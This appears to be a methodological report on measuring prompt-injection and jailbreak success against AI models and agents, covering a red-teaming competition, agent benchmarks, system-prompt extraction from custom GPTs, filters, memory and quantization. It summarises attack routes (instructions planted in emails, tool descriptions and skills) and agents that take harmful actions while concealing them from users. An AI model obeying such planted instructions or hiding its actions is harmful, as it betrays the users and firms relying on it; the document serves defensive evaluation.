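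An evaluator can separate the two explanations by running the same attacking program in three ways, each allowing ten replies per goal. Suppose the program reaches 30% of the goals by sending one prompt in ten fresh conversations, 45% by rewriting the prompt after each refusal but still starting a fresh conversation every time, and 50% in one continuous ten-turn conversation. Adapting to the replies then accounts for 15 of the 20 extra percentage points, and the model's exposure to the history accounts for the other 5.

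*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to this design. Its multi-turn attacks use one conversation of up to five turns, and its single-turn attacks make roughly the same number of calls to the target. One of the single-turn attacks revises its prompt up to five times, but the target doesn't see the earlier attempts. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that an equal number of responses doesn't necessarily mean equal effort.

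Comparisons between multi-turn attacks need the same care. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions, then with a limit of 10 for all. They also tested the effect of requiring three judges to agree on each success. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

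| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Equal limits, own judge | Equal limits, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. CoA drops 12 points under the tighter limits and another 36 under the stricter judging. The study tested no single-turn attacks, so it can't show whether any of the five attacks would beat ordinary retries.

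Multi-turn attacks don't always succeed against the newest models. Seven ready-made multi-turn attacks in *SEMA-Auto* succeeded on between 0% and 6.3% of HarmBench requests against GPT-6 Astra. An attacker trained specifically against that model succeeded on 38.4% in conversations of up to ten turns. Another attacker with similar training, which writes all of its messages in advance, succeeded on 26.4%. Reading the model's replies probably helped the first attacker, although the two differ in other ways too.

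### The March 2026 competition

Another issue in testing agents is how much the attacker knows about the agent's task. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 gave attackers a lot of information. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in data that 13 models would read. Gray Swan ran the competition with model developers, AISI and CAISI.

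The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message.

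After removing duplicates, the organisers counted about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measured by scenario, the same models look much more vulnerable. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (Dziemian and colleagues left the four scenarios of a trial round out of their final results.)

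Several design choices affect these rates, and not all in the same direction.

| Choice | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Attackers saw the earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger | Raises it, because real attackers would often have to guess |
| The organisers had providers' filters switched off | Raises it compared with products that use such filters |
| Most attacks had to stay hidden from the user | Lowers it for anyone who cares only about the harmful action |
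| The agent acted for one turn, though it could call tools several times | Lowers it compared with attacks that can follow up |
| Judges assessed an attempt only if the participant submitted it | Lowers it if participants failed to submit some successes |
| Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack | Could move it either way |
| Most models ran with reasoning off | Could move it either way |

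Requiring attacks to stay hidden nearly halved the measured success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those attacks also passed the check on its final message, which gives the reported 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant because a firm can lose an invoice whether or not the assistant mentions it.

Participants submitted 67,634 attempts for judging. The other 204,000 or so count as failures, although no judge assessed them. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so they probably submitted most of their successes. If 1% of the unsubmitted attempts were also successes, the overall success rate would be 3.9% instead of 3.2%.

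Because participants chose their own targets, each model's attack success rate depends partly on which scenarios they spent their time on. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 10% of the time in an easy scenario and never in a hard one. The model's rate is 8% if participants make 80% of their attempts in the easy scenario, and 2% if they make 20% there. The organisers hid the models' names and varied the default choice to spread attention more evenly, and most models attracted 130 to 160 people.

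The models are harder to compare because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 ran with reasoning on, while the others ran with it off. When the organisers later ran a selection of successful attacks against Kimi K2 in both modes, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without, but a result from one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning would have helped the others.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because the attackers knew more than real ones usually would. Equally skilled attackers with less information would probably succeed less often. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failures and experiments, and a serious attacker would use only the attacks that work best. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.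 Someone with a proven attack for the right scenario therefore had a chance of around 50% or more against Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% for the average attempt.

The number of successes also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The 0.5% is this group's success rate per attempt under these rules, and a skilled attacker might succeed more often, even within one turn. Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

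The ranking is better supported than the absolute rates, since it stayed largely stable throughout the competition. The published error bars are probably too narrow. For agents with tools, the interval runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, about what 90,000 independent attempts would give, but a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as valuable for revealing the attacks that dedicated adversaries can find, which is a safer use of the data than estimating how often real attacks would succeed.

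### Simulated tools and checkable environments

In some of the competition's scenarios, a language model simulated the tools and generated their results. In others, the organisers prepared the results in advance. A model can respond to any tool call, but its results may be inconsistent. For example, it may list an email that the agent has just deleted. Prepared results are consistent but cover only what the evaluator foresaw. Evaluators can instead build a working copy of each service, which takes more work but lets the agent's actions change stored data that the evaluator can inspect afterwards.

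Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, did this for more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An evaluator can reset each service to a saved state, replay an attack and check, for instance, whether money moved. Checking the service matters because some agents carried out a harmful action but ended with a refusal, and a judge that read only the final message could mark the attack as failed.

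Uchibeke shows that counting an agent's requests instead of their effects can be misleading. In one setting, the agent tried to make a payment in 79.4% of runs, but its instructions allowed documented payments to one approved recipient, and money went to anyone else in only 25 of 34,972 runs. Model judges that read the transcripts were an unreliable substitute for checking the payments. Across the whole study, one judge found 99.1% of the forbidden payments and the other only 64.4%.

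The DTap benchmark contains 1,998 tasks with indirect injections, 1,878 in which the user is the attacker, and 2,806 ordinary tasks that test whether an agent still does its job. The success rate of indirect injections ranged from 17.7% for GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw framework (the software that connects the model to its tools) to 55.7% for Gemini 3 Pro in Google's framework. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent against both kinds of attack, but indirect injections succeeded against it 25.2% of the time, more often than against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw.

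The overall rates combine attackers with very different kinds of access. Attacks on the Gemini agent succeeded 26.7% of the time when the attacker planted text in the environment, such as in an email, 63.4% when the attacker altered a tool's description, and 83.3% when the attack came through a skill, a set of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. A stranger can send an email but usually can't rewrite a firm's tool descriptions, so for a firm worried about strangers, the 26.7% rate is more relevant than the overall 55.7%.

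Chen and colleagues also conclude that the framework can matter more than the model. With GPT-5.2, indirect injections succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks differed by only two points (80.5% and 78.5%). But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and they chose them because they had worked against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework. The attacks may therefore suit that framework better than OpenClaw. Measuring how much of the 11-point gap comes from the framework itself would require new attacks developed against each version, which the platform's automated attacker could supply.

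### Designing the test for the email assistant

The firm's threat model assumes attackers who get one email through and can't see the assistant's replies. The evaluator can test for these attackers with one email per attack, as long as the assistant has enough steps to finish its task. But if the assistant sends replies without approval, an outsider can read them and write back, so the evaluator could then allow threads of up to five emails. As a control, the same attacking program should also get five separate tries, each with a fresh copy of the mailbox, and see the reply to each try before writing the next email.

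The evaluator should inject instructions in places that an outsider can write to, such as the body of an email, an attachment or a calendar invitation, and report a rate for each. A separate test should use altered tool descriptions to show what happens if a supplier is compromised. If the assistant has a memory, the evaluator can plant an instruction in one session and give the assistant an ordinary task in the next. The two sessions count as one test, so the evaluator should clear the memory only after the second.

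The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows. In one version of the test, the attacker could know only that the firm uses an AI assistant, and in another, the attacker could also know the assistant's instructions and the layout of the mailbox. If attacks succeed 3% of the time in the first version and 20% in the second, much of the firm's protection depends on keeping that information secret.

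Evaluators need to set the stopping rule before the test starts. For example, each attack could end when company data reaches the test mail server or after five emails, whichever comes first. If the attacking program uses a judge to decide when to stop, a different judge should score the result. Otherwise, a false positive from the judge both ends the attack and counts as a success. *SEMA-Auto* notes that two competing attacks had this advantage on HarmBench because the classifier that guided them also scored them.

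The evaluator should record the email at which each attack succeeded, and can then calculate the success rate for any limit from one to five emails without further runs. Restarting the whole thread several times measures something different, so those results need a second curve. *MJ* (2026) reports its attacks with one curve for the number of turns in a conversation and another for the number of conversations.

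## Carrying a result over to a deployed system

The firm's evaluator tested models A and B in a copy of a mailbox, but employees will use a finished product. The provider's software in that product adds instructions, blocks some messages, limits what the assistant can reach and may ask for approval before anything leaves the company. The attack success rates from the test, 6% for A and 10% for B, may therefore be too high or too low for the finished product, and their order may reverse. For example, if a filter in A's product stops 3 of the 12 successful emails and a filter in B's stops 16 of the 20, then 9 attacks succeed against A and 4 against B.

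Two products can also use the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are looser. An evaluator who asked both for help with hacking could get very different success rates from the same model.

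### What a product adds to a model

Evaluators often test a model through its API, the interface developers use to build products on it. The table lists what such a test can leave out and how each omission affects the estimate of risk.

| Part of the product | What it does | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Tell the model what the product is for and how to behave | Overstates the risk if they contain safety rules. Understates it if they tell the assistant to act on whatever arrives. |
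| Input and output filters | Block suspicious messages and replies | Overstates the risk. |
| Permissions | Determine which data and actions the assistant can reach | Overstates the risk if the product can't carry out the harmful action. Understates it if the product can reach more than the test setup could. |
| Retrieved data | Brings emails, files and web pages into the model's input | Understates the risk, because each source gives outsiders a way in. |
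| Memory | Carries text from one session to the next | Understates the risk, because one bad entry can affect many sessions. |
| Human confirmation | Holds an action until a person approves it | Overstates the risk, provided that people read what they approve. |
| Account bans | Shut out users who keep trying | Overstates the risk of jailbreaks. Makes no difference to a stranger who sends emails and has no account to lose. |
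| Updates | Change any of the above | Can go either way. |

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the hidden safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, than through the API without instructions. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic again found that the instructions on claude.ai helped. An API test therefore overstated the risk for people who use the website. It reflected the risk more accurately for a firm that builds its own assistant on the API, because the assistant doesn't have the website's instructions unless the firm copies them.

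Outside testers cannot always copy a deployed system's instructions and tools. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), reports that a hacker known as Pliny extracted the instructions and tool definitions that Fable 5.2 receives in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran to 953,659 characters and covered 128 tools, while the instructions Anthropic had published for the model ran to 31,881. The two figures describe different products, because Anthropic publishes the instructions for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code (Willison, 2026). An outsider who gives the model the published instructions has therefore not rebuilt Claude Code, and has to test the real product to learn how it behaves.

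A filter can change which model answers a prompt. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers screen prompts to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a prompt, the product can refuse it or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A success rate for Fable 5 on hacking requests may therefore include answers that Fable 5 didn't write.

### Adding up the layers

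Suppose attackers send the firm 10,000 emails with hidden instructions, and 100 of them (1%) would fool the model if there were no filter. The firm adds a filter that stops 90% of the 10,000. The firm would then suffer 10 compromises only if the filter also stops 90% of the 100 dangerous emails.

That answer assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, so that the filter is as likely to stop an email that would fool the model as one that wouldn't. The filter stops 9,000 emails, which could include all 100 dangerous ones, leaving no compromises. It also lets 1,000 emails through, and those could include all 100, in which case it has prevented nothing. If *a* is the chance that an email would fool the model and *b* the chance that it gets past the filter, the two rates alone establish only that

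$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{compromise})\;\le\;\min(a,\,b)$$

With *a* at 1% and *b* at 10%, the limits are 0 and 1%, or 0 and 100 compromises.

The worst case, in which the filter misses every dangerous email, is quite plausible. Say that 9,000 of the emails are crude copies of published attacks and 1,000 are carefully disguised. If developers trained both the model and the filter on published attacks, both will handle the crude copies well, and all 100 dangerous emails will be among the 1,000 that the filter misses. Evading the filter can also make an attack less effective against the model. For example, an attacker might encode an instruction so heavily to get it past the filter that the model can't read it.

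Adding layers lowers the estimate obtained by multiplying their failure rates, but it doesn't by itself lower the upper limit on compromises. If employees also have to approve every outgoing message, and they reject 80% of the harmful ones, multiplying gives 2 compromises. The upper limit is still 100, because the 100 emails that fool the model and pass the filter could all lead to requests that look ordinary to employees. An 80% rejection rate measured on all harmful requests in a separate test would not apply to requests that had already passed two other checks. If the 80% were measured on the requests that passed both checks, the limit would fall to 20.

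The firm therefore has to measure the joint rate on the whole system. Sending random test emails is slow, because at a true rate of 0.1%, a set of 200 would produce no successes about 82% of the time. A quicker method is to collect 100 emails that fool the unprotected assistant and send those to the protected one. If 10 succeed, about a tenth of the dangerous emails get through, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 17.4%. The evaluator should confirm beforehand that each email works repeatedly. Otherwise some will fail the second time by chance, and the evaluator will wrongly attribute those failures to the filter. This method misses attacks developed against the whole product.

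Repeated attempts also reduce a filter's advantage. If each attempt fools the model 5% of the time and an independent filter stops 90% of attempts, the chance of success per attempt falls from 5% to 0.5%. After 200 independent attempts, the attacker succeeds 63% of the time with the filter and almost 100% without it. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer, its extra safeguards had a similarly limited effect, reducing the attacker's successes by only about a quarter after 200 attempts.

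Developers sometimes test their filters on an attack that has already happened. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented it. This result is useful evidence about that incident but weaker evidence about future ones, because one case isn't enough to estimate how often the safeguards fail.

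### Tests of finished products

In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), Wu, Wu and Zheng attacked 96 custom GPTs, the top-ranked ones in every category of OpenAI's store. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and tools. A plain request to repeat the hidden instructions worked on 77 (80.2%). The researchers tried 12 other, more elaborate attacks on the 19 that resisted, and the best one worked on 16. A developer who relies on keeping instructions secret therefore has little protection.

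They also tried to make the GPTs misuse three built-in tools, for instance by listing the top-level folders of the machine that runs their code. A GPT counted as compromised if any of three tries worked. The request succeeded in 40.5% of the 153 combinations of GPT and tool when the attacker typed it into the chat, 92.2% when the attacker put it in another application that the GPT could read, and 95.4% when the attacker used an uploaded file.

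Wu and colleagues tried these two indirect routes on all 153 combinations, but tried the elaborate direct attacks only on the 91 that had resisted the plain request. They conclude that the indirect routes far outperform every direct attack, the best of which reached 75.8%. An attacker who tried the plain request first and then the best elaborate attack would have succeeded in 131 of the 153 combinations, or 86%. That reduces the gap from about 16 points to less than 7, although this attacker gets six tries instead of three.

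The 92.2% is closer to a jailbreak rate than to the rate at which a stranger could hijack a GPT. In these tests, the user got around the GPT's restrictions by moving a request out of the chat and into an application or file, then telling the GPT to carry out the commands it found there. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page can't count on the user's help.

In pilot runs, GPTs that had recognised one attack became more likely to refuse similar ones later in the conversation. Wu and colleagues prevented this carry-over by starting a new chat for every attempt and switching off memory and personalisation. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but it excludes an effect that may protect or endanger real users, many of whom leave memory on.

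They acknowledge that the sample is small but argue that it represents the store's three million GPTs because all of them share the same basic parts. If the 96 GPTs were a random sample, the interval around 80.2% would run from about 71% to 87%, but popular GPTs may differ from obscure ones in how carefully their developers wrote the instructions. Wu and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from a five-month study of the 10,000 leading GPTs, which found nearly 90% of hidden instructions exposed.

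Their defence is harder to generalise. They rebuilt some of the GPTs, added protective wording to the instructions and repeated the attacks. The leak rate for the instructions fell from 96.3% to zero. The percentages imply 27 rebuilt GPTs, so even for these attacks the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The protective wording also listed attack types from the same collection as the test attacks. The defence may do much worse against an attacker who has read that wording.

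Memory creates a risk that needs no attacker. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, studied what happens when a developer tells a coding assistant to remember an unsafe habit, such as using an outdated method of scrambling data "for ease of debugging". They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 programming tasks, with three runs per task. For each task they stored a preference that matched the weakness the task was designed to reveal, then asked for the code in a separate session. Depending on the product and the programming language, the rate of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. (These figures average the rates for one, two and three attempts.)

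The researchers also gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same text in the prompt instead of in memory, as a test of the model alone might do to imitate the memory feature. The table covers 300 outputs for each product in each condition.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code, no preference | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Vulnerable code, preference in the user's prompt | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| Vulnerable code, preference in memory | 64.0% | 70.3% |
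| Vulnerable outputs with a warning, preference in the prompt | 67.4% | 57.5% |
| Vulnerable outputs with a warning, preference in memory | 27.6% | 15.2% |

The difference between 61.3% and 64.0% could easily be chance, and the difference for Gemini is only moderately convincing because the 300 outputs come from 100 tasks. The difference in warnings is much larger. An evaluator who imitated memory by pasting the preference into the prompt would have expected the assistant to warn the developer more than half the time, but with real memory it seldom did.

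The study measures what happens when memory contains a relevant bad preference, so it probably exaggerates the effect on an average user, whose memory holds many entries unrelated to the task. The products are also hard to rank because Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Gemini in July and August 2025, and Qwen and Grok between March and May 2026. Differences between the two pairs may reflect when they were tested. The researchers give the dates because providers update these services often, and more studies of products should do the same.

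### Injection results in system cards

Buyers who can't run their own tests often turn to system cards. The figures in these cards are hard to compare because developers differ in how many attempts they allow, which safeguards they leave on and what task they give the agent.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections against a coding agent using Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with 200 attempts per scenario. The figure for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. What 0.41% means for a buyer depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and every scenario is equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the same attacker would fail in more than 99% of them.

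OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. This means 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, a difference of nearly 300 times. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. Only the indirect figure is relevant to the email firm, because its attackers are strangers who write emails.

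Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon against a much more persistent attacker, with up to 320 tries per scenario. The rates of 34%, 2.87% and 0.41% don't show that Gemini is the weakest of the three, because they describe different attackers in different settings, and the 34% was measured without protection that Google's customers would normally have.

A single card can cover more than one product. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the two models' joint card, which has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. The products differ only in their safeguards, so a reader has to check which safeguards were on when each rate was measured.

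A shared outside benchmark removes some of these differences. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. But when the attack success rate on existing benchmarks falls to zero, the attacks may be too weak. The security company PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach* around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

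### Incidents and monitoring

Incidents show that an attack can work against a real product with all of its layers in place. EchoLeak, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. According to Cross, an indirect injection could take data out of the company without the user doing anything. In June 2026, Mascellino reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security firm LayerX had got several AI-powered browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their own safeguards.

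Neither case gives a success rate, because that also requires the number of attempts. When a firm discovers three successful injections in a year, the rate is 10% if attackers planted 30 messages and 0.001% if they planted 300,000, and the firm rarely knows how many they planted. Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. A buyer can't turn that into an expected loss without knowing how often breaches happen.

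The numerator in incident counts is also unreliable, because the counts miss attacks that nobody noticed and can include events that weren't attacks. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), which is based on a news article about the model's launch. A rise in such entries may mean more attacks or just more news about AI. Searches of public code have a similar limitation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found about 24,300 matches on GitHub for phrases that combine a stated preference, an insecure setting and a mention of debugging. They present this as a sign that their scenario is plausible, and state that it is not an estimate of how common the scenario is.

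A firm can estimate the missing numbers for its own product. Suppose its monitoring finds four real leaks in a year. To learn how many it misses, the firm stages 20 harmless leaks to an address it controls, without telling the people who watch the alerts. They catch 8, or 40%, which suggests that about 10 real leaks occurred that year. The uncertainty in the 40% alone gives a range of roughly 7 to 18, and the estimate assumes that real leaks are as easy to spot as staged ones.

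Employees can estimate the denominator by inspecting a random sample of incoming emails. If 3 of 1,000 contain hidden instructions and the assistant reads two million emails a year, attackers planted about 6,000 of them. Ten successes would then be a rate of about 0.17%. This rough denominator is much better than none, but because the sample contained only three planted emails, the true number could be a third of 6,000 or three times as many.

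Developers also build tests from real usage data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from its products and from human testers. Such requests are more realistic than invented ones, but because OpenAI picked difficult ones, the results don't show how often either model responds unsafely in ordinary use.

### Making the case for transfer

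An evaluator who wants to apply a test result to a product should first list the differences between the test setup and the product. For the email assistant, these might include the provider's filter, the approval step, the length of real threads and the memory feature. The evaluator then asks which differences could change the decision. A different screen layout probably couldn't, but the filter could because it might prevent anywhere from none to all of the compromises.

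Each difference that matters needs its own test. The evaluator can run the same attacks with the filter on and off, and with memory empty and full. To test the approval step, the evaluator should mix a few harmful requests into a normal day's requests for employees to handle, because people who know they are in a security test will read more carefully than usual. A last round of attacks should target the complete product. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a general four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. In a separate draft on automated benchmarks, NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation.

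The claim also needs a date, because a provider can change the product without changing the model's name. Willison points out that Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 date from October 2025 and were updated in January 2026. Breunig (2026) compares the instructions for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and finds that even rules for bullet points had been rewritten. A new model can also respond differently to the firm's own instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has sections on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models, since the new model handles some of them differently. A firm that upgrades and keeps its old approval rules should retest them.

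A defensible claim for the firm might read: "Between 1 and 14 December, with the provider's filter on and approval required for outside addresses, 4 of 200 test emails caused the assistant to send out company data." The firm can then repeat the test every month and after any update the provider announces. With 200 emails, it will detect only large changes. It needs about 370 emails in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6%, treating the rounds as independent. It should also add new attacks from time to time, since the old ones will become outdated.

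Between rounds, the firm depends on monitoring, and it should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. One confirmed leak to an outside address without approval would be a sensible trigger, because the approval step should have prevented it. OpenAI revised its own claims in this way in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the card, it expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

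## Which models a result holds for

The firm's claim covers one product for two weeks in December, but others may want to apply it more widely. Someone choosing an assistant next spring could take "6% for model A" to describe whatever the provider then sells under that name. A researcher could cite the figure as evidence about language models in general.

A claim about a snapshot (one exact, dated version of a model) needs enough tests of that version under stated settings. A claim about a product name needs tests of several versions over time, or a guarantee that the provider won't change the version. A claim about language models in general needs tests of models that differ in ways that might affect the result, and a reason to expect untested models to behave like them. Running more test emails on the same version helps only with the claim about the snapshot. *From Prompts to Constructs*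 (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, warns against treating repeated responses from one version as if they came from separate participants.

### Versions and compressed copies

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) measured how much attack success depends on the exact model version. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential and made 1,000 attempts per configuration to extract it, spread evenly over 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% against the next. For three snapshots of GPT-4o, the rates were all about 1% or less, so the version matters more for some products than for others.

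A judge can change in the same way. When Evertz and colleagues used OpenAI models to detect hateful posts, one GPT-4 snapshot found 82% of them and a later one found 41%. An evaluator should therefore record the judge's snapshot as well as the target's.

Open models also vary because people often run them in quantized form, which stores each weight (a number the model learned in training) with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values. The table shows attack success rates for copies from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke.

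| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |

The two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama differ by more than 40 points, so "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" isn't enough to identify the model tested. Quantization may not explain every gap in the table. The two unquantized versions of Llama 2 also differ by more than chance would normally produce in 1,000 independent attempts each, so something else in the setup, such as the prompt format, may have differed. Evertz and colleagues present the results as illustrations and warn against generalising the size of the effects. The models are also several generations old.

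Newer studies confirm that quantization can change a model's resistance, but not always for the worse. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with their originals. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts and the copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. Qwen 2.5 3B became less resistant in a second test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the copy 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

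Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise, produced changes that averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed the models' behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, and two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. A check of general quality may not reveal the difference. With half the real error, Llama's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but the rate at which it complied with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points.

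*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found the same problem in a more dangerous direction. Of 11 copies made with two common 4-bit methods, seven refused less often, by about 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of their text looked acceptable. But some apparent losses of safety may be judging errors. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that Qwen3 1.7B fulfilled 57% of unsafe requests in its original form and 78% as a 4-bit copy, but 42% of the copy's responses were incoherent.

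These studies all tested small open models. Customers of hosted models often can't tell whether the same concern applies to them, because few hosts disclose the numerical precision they use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only one of seven hosting services did. Hosts can also add their own safeguards. Microsoft's Azure, for example, runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply.

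Abraham and Bucknall also reviewed nine model providers. All nine offer dated or numbered identifiers, but customers can instead use an alias, a fixed name that the provider can point to a newer model. The alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had evaluated, though some of its published figures were the highest results from several internal snapshots. No provider let outsiders verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. The study examined disclosure and ran no attacks, so it did not measure how much resistance to attacks changes when the model behind a name changes.

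### Three models and an impossible interval

Suppose a researcher tries a set of injections on three models and gets success rates of 2%, 9% and 31%. The mean is 14% and the standard deviation is 15.1 percentage points. If the models were a random sample from a larger population, the usual 95% interval for the population's mean would be

$$14\% \pm 4.30 \times \frac{15.1\%}{\sqrt{3}}, \quad \text{or } -24\% \text{ to } 52\%$$

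The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three values give a very uncertain estimate of the spread.

A success rate of −24% is impossible. The formula assumes that success rates follow a bell curve, which can extend below zero, and three values are too few to justify that assumption. Cutting the interval off at zero would only hide the problem. The researcher could instead calculate with the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. The interval then runs from 0.2% to 82% for the typical model, and from almost 0% to 99.5% for a fourth model drawn from the same population. Even with this more suitable formula, results from three such different models provide almost no information about other models.

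The individual results can still be sound. With 200 independent tests per model, the Wilson intervals are 0.8% to 5.0%, 5.8% to 13.8% and 25.0% to 37.7%. They don't overlap, which is good evidence that the models differ. Reporting the three rates is more useful than reporting their mean, which doesn't describe any of the models.

The three models are also probably not a random sample of any population. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would count as a representative sample of language models. If the population is every released model, modified copies of a few open models could dominate it. If each model is weighted by its number of users, a few commercial products will dominate. The average success rate could be very different in these two populations.

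Treating models as a random sample can still help estimate how much they vary, provided there are enough of them. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages affect models' judgements, does this with 12 models from five providers, but its author declines to extrapolate to untested model families. Mandujano Reyes treats only the questions as a random sample and the models as fixed, so the conclusions apply only to the six models compared. Treating models as fixed is also safer for a study with only three models.

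### Models that are related

Researchers tend to test whichever models are easy to obtain, and many of those are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models that descended from six separately trained ones. If models with the same ancestor all reacted to an attack in the same way, testing all 21 would provide only six independent results.

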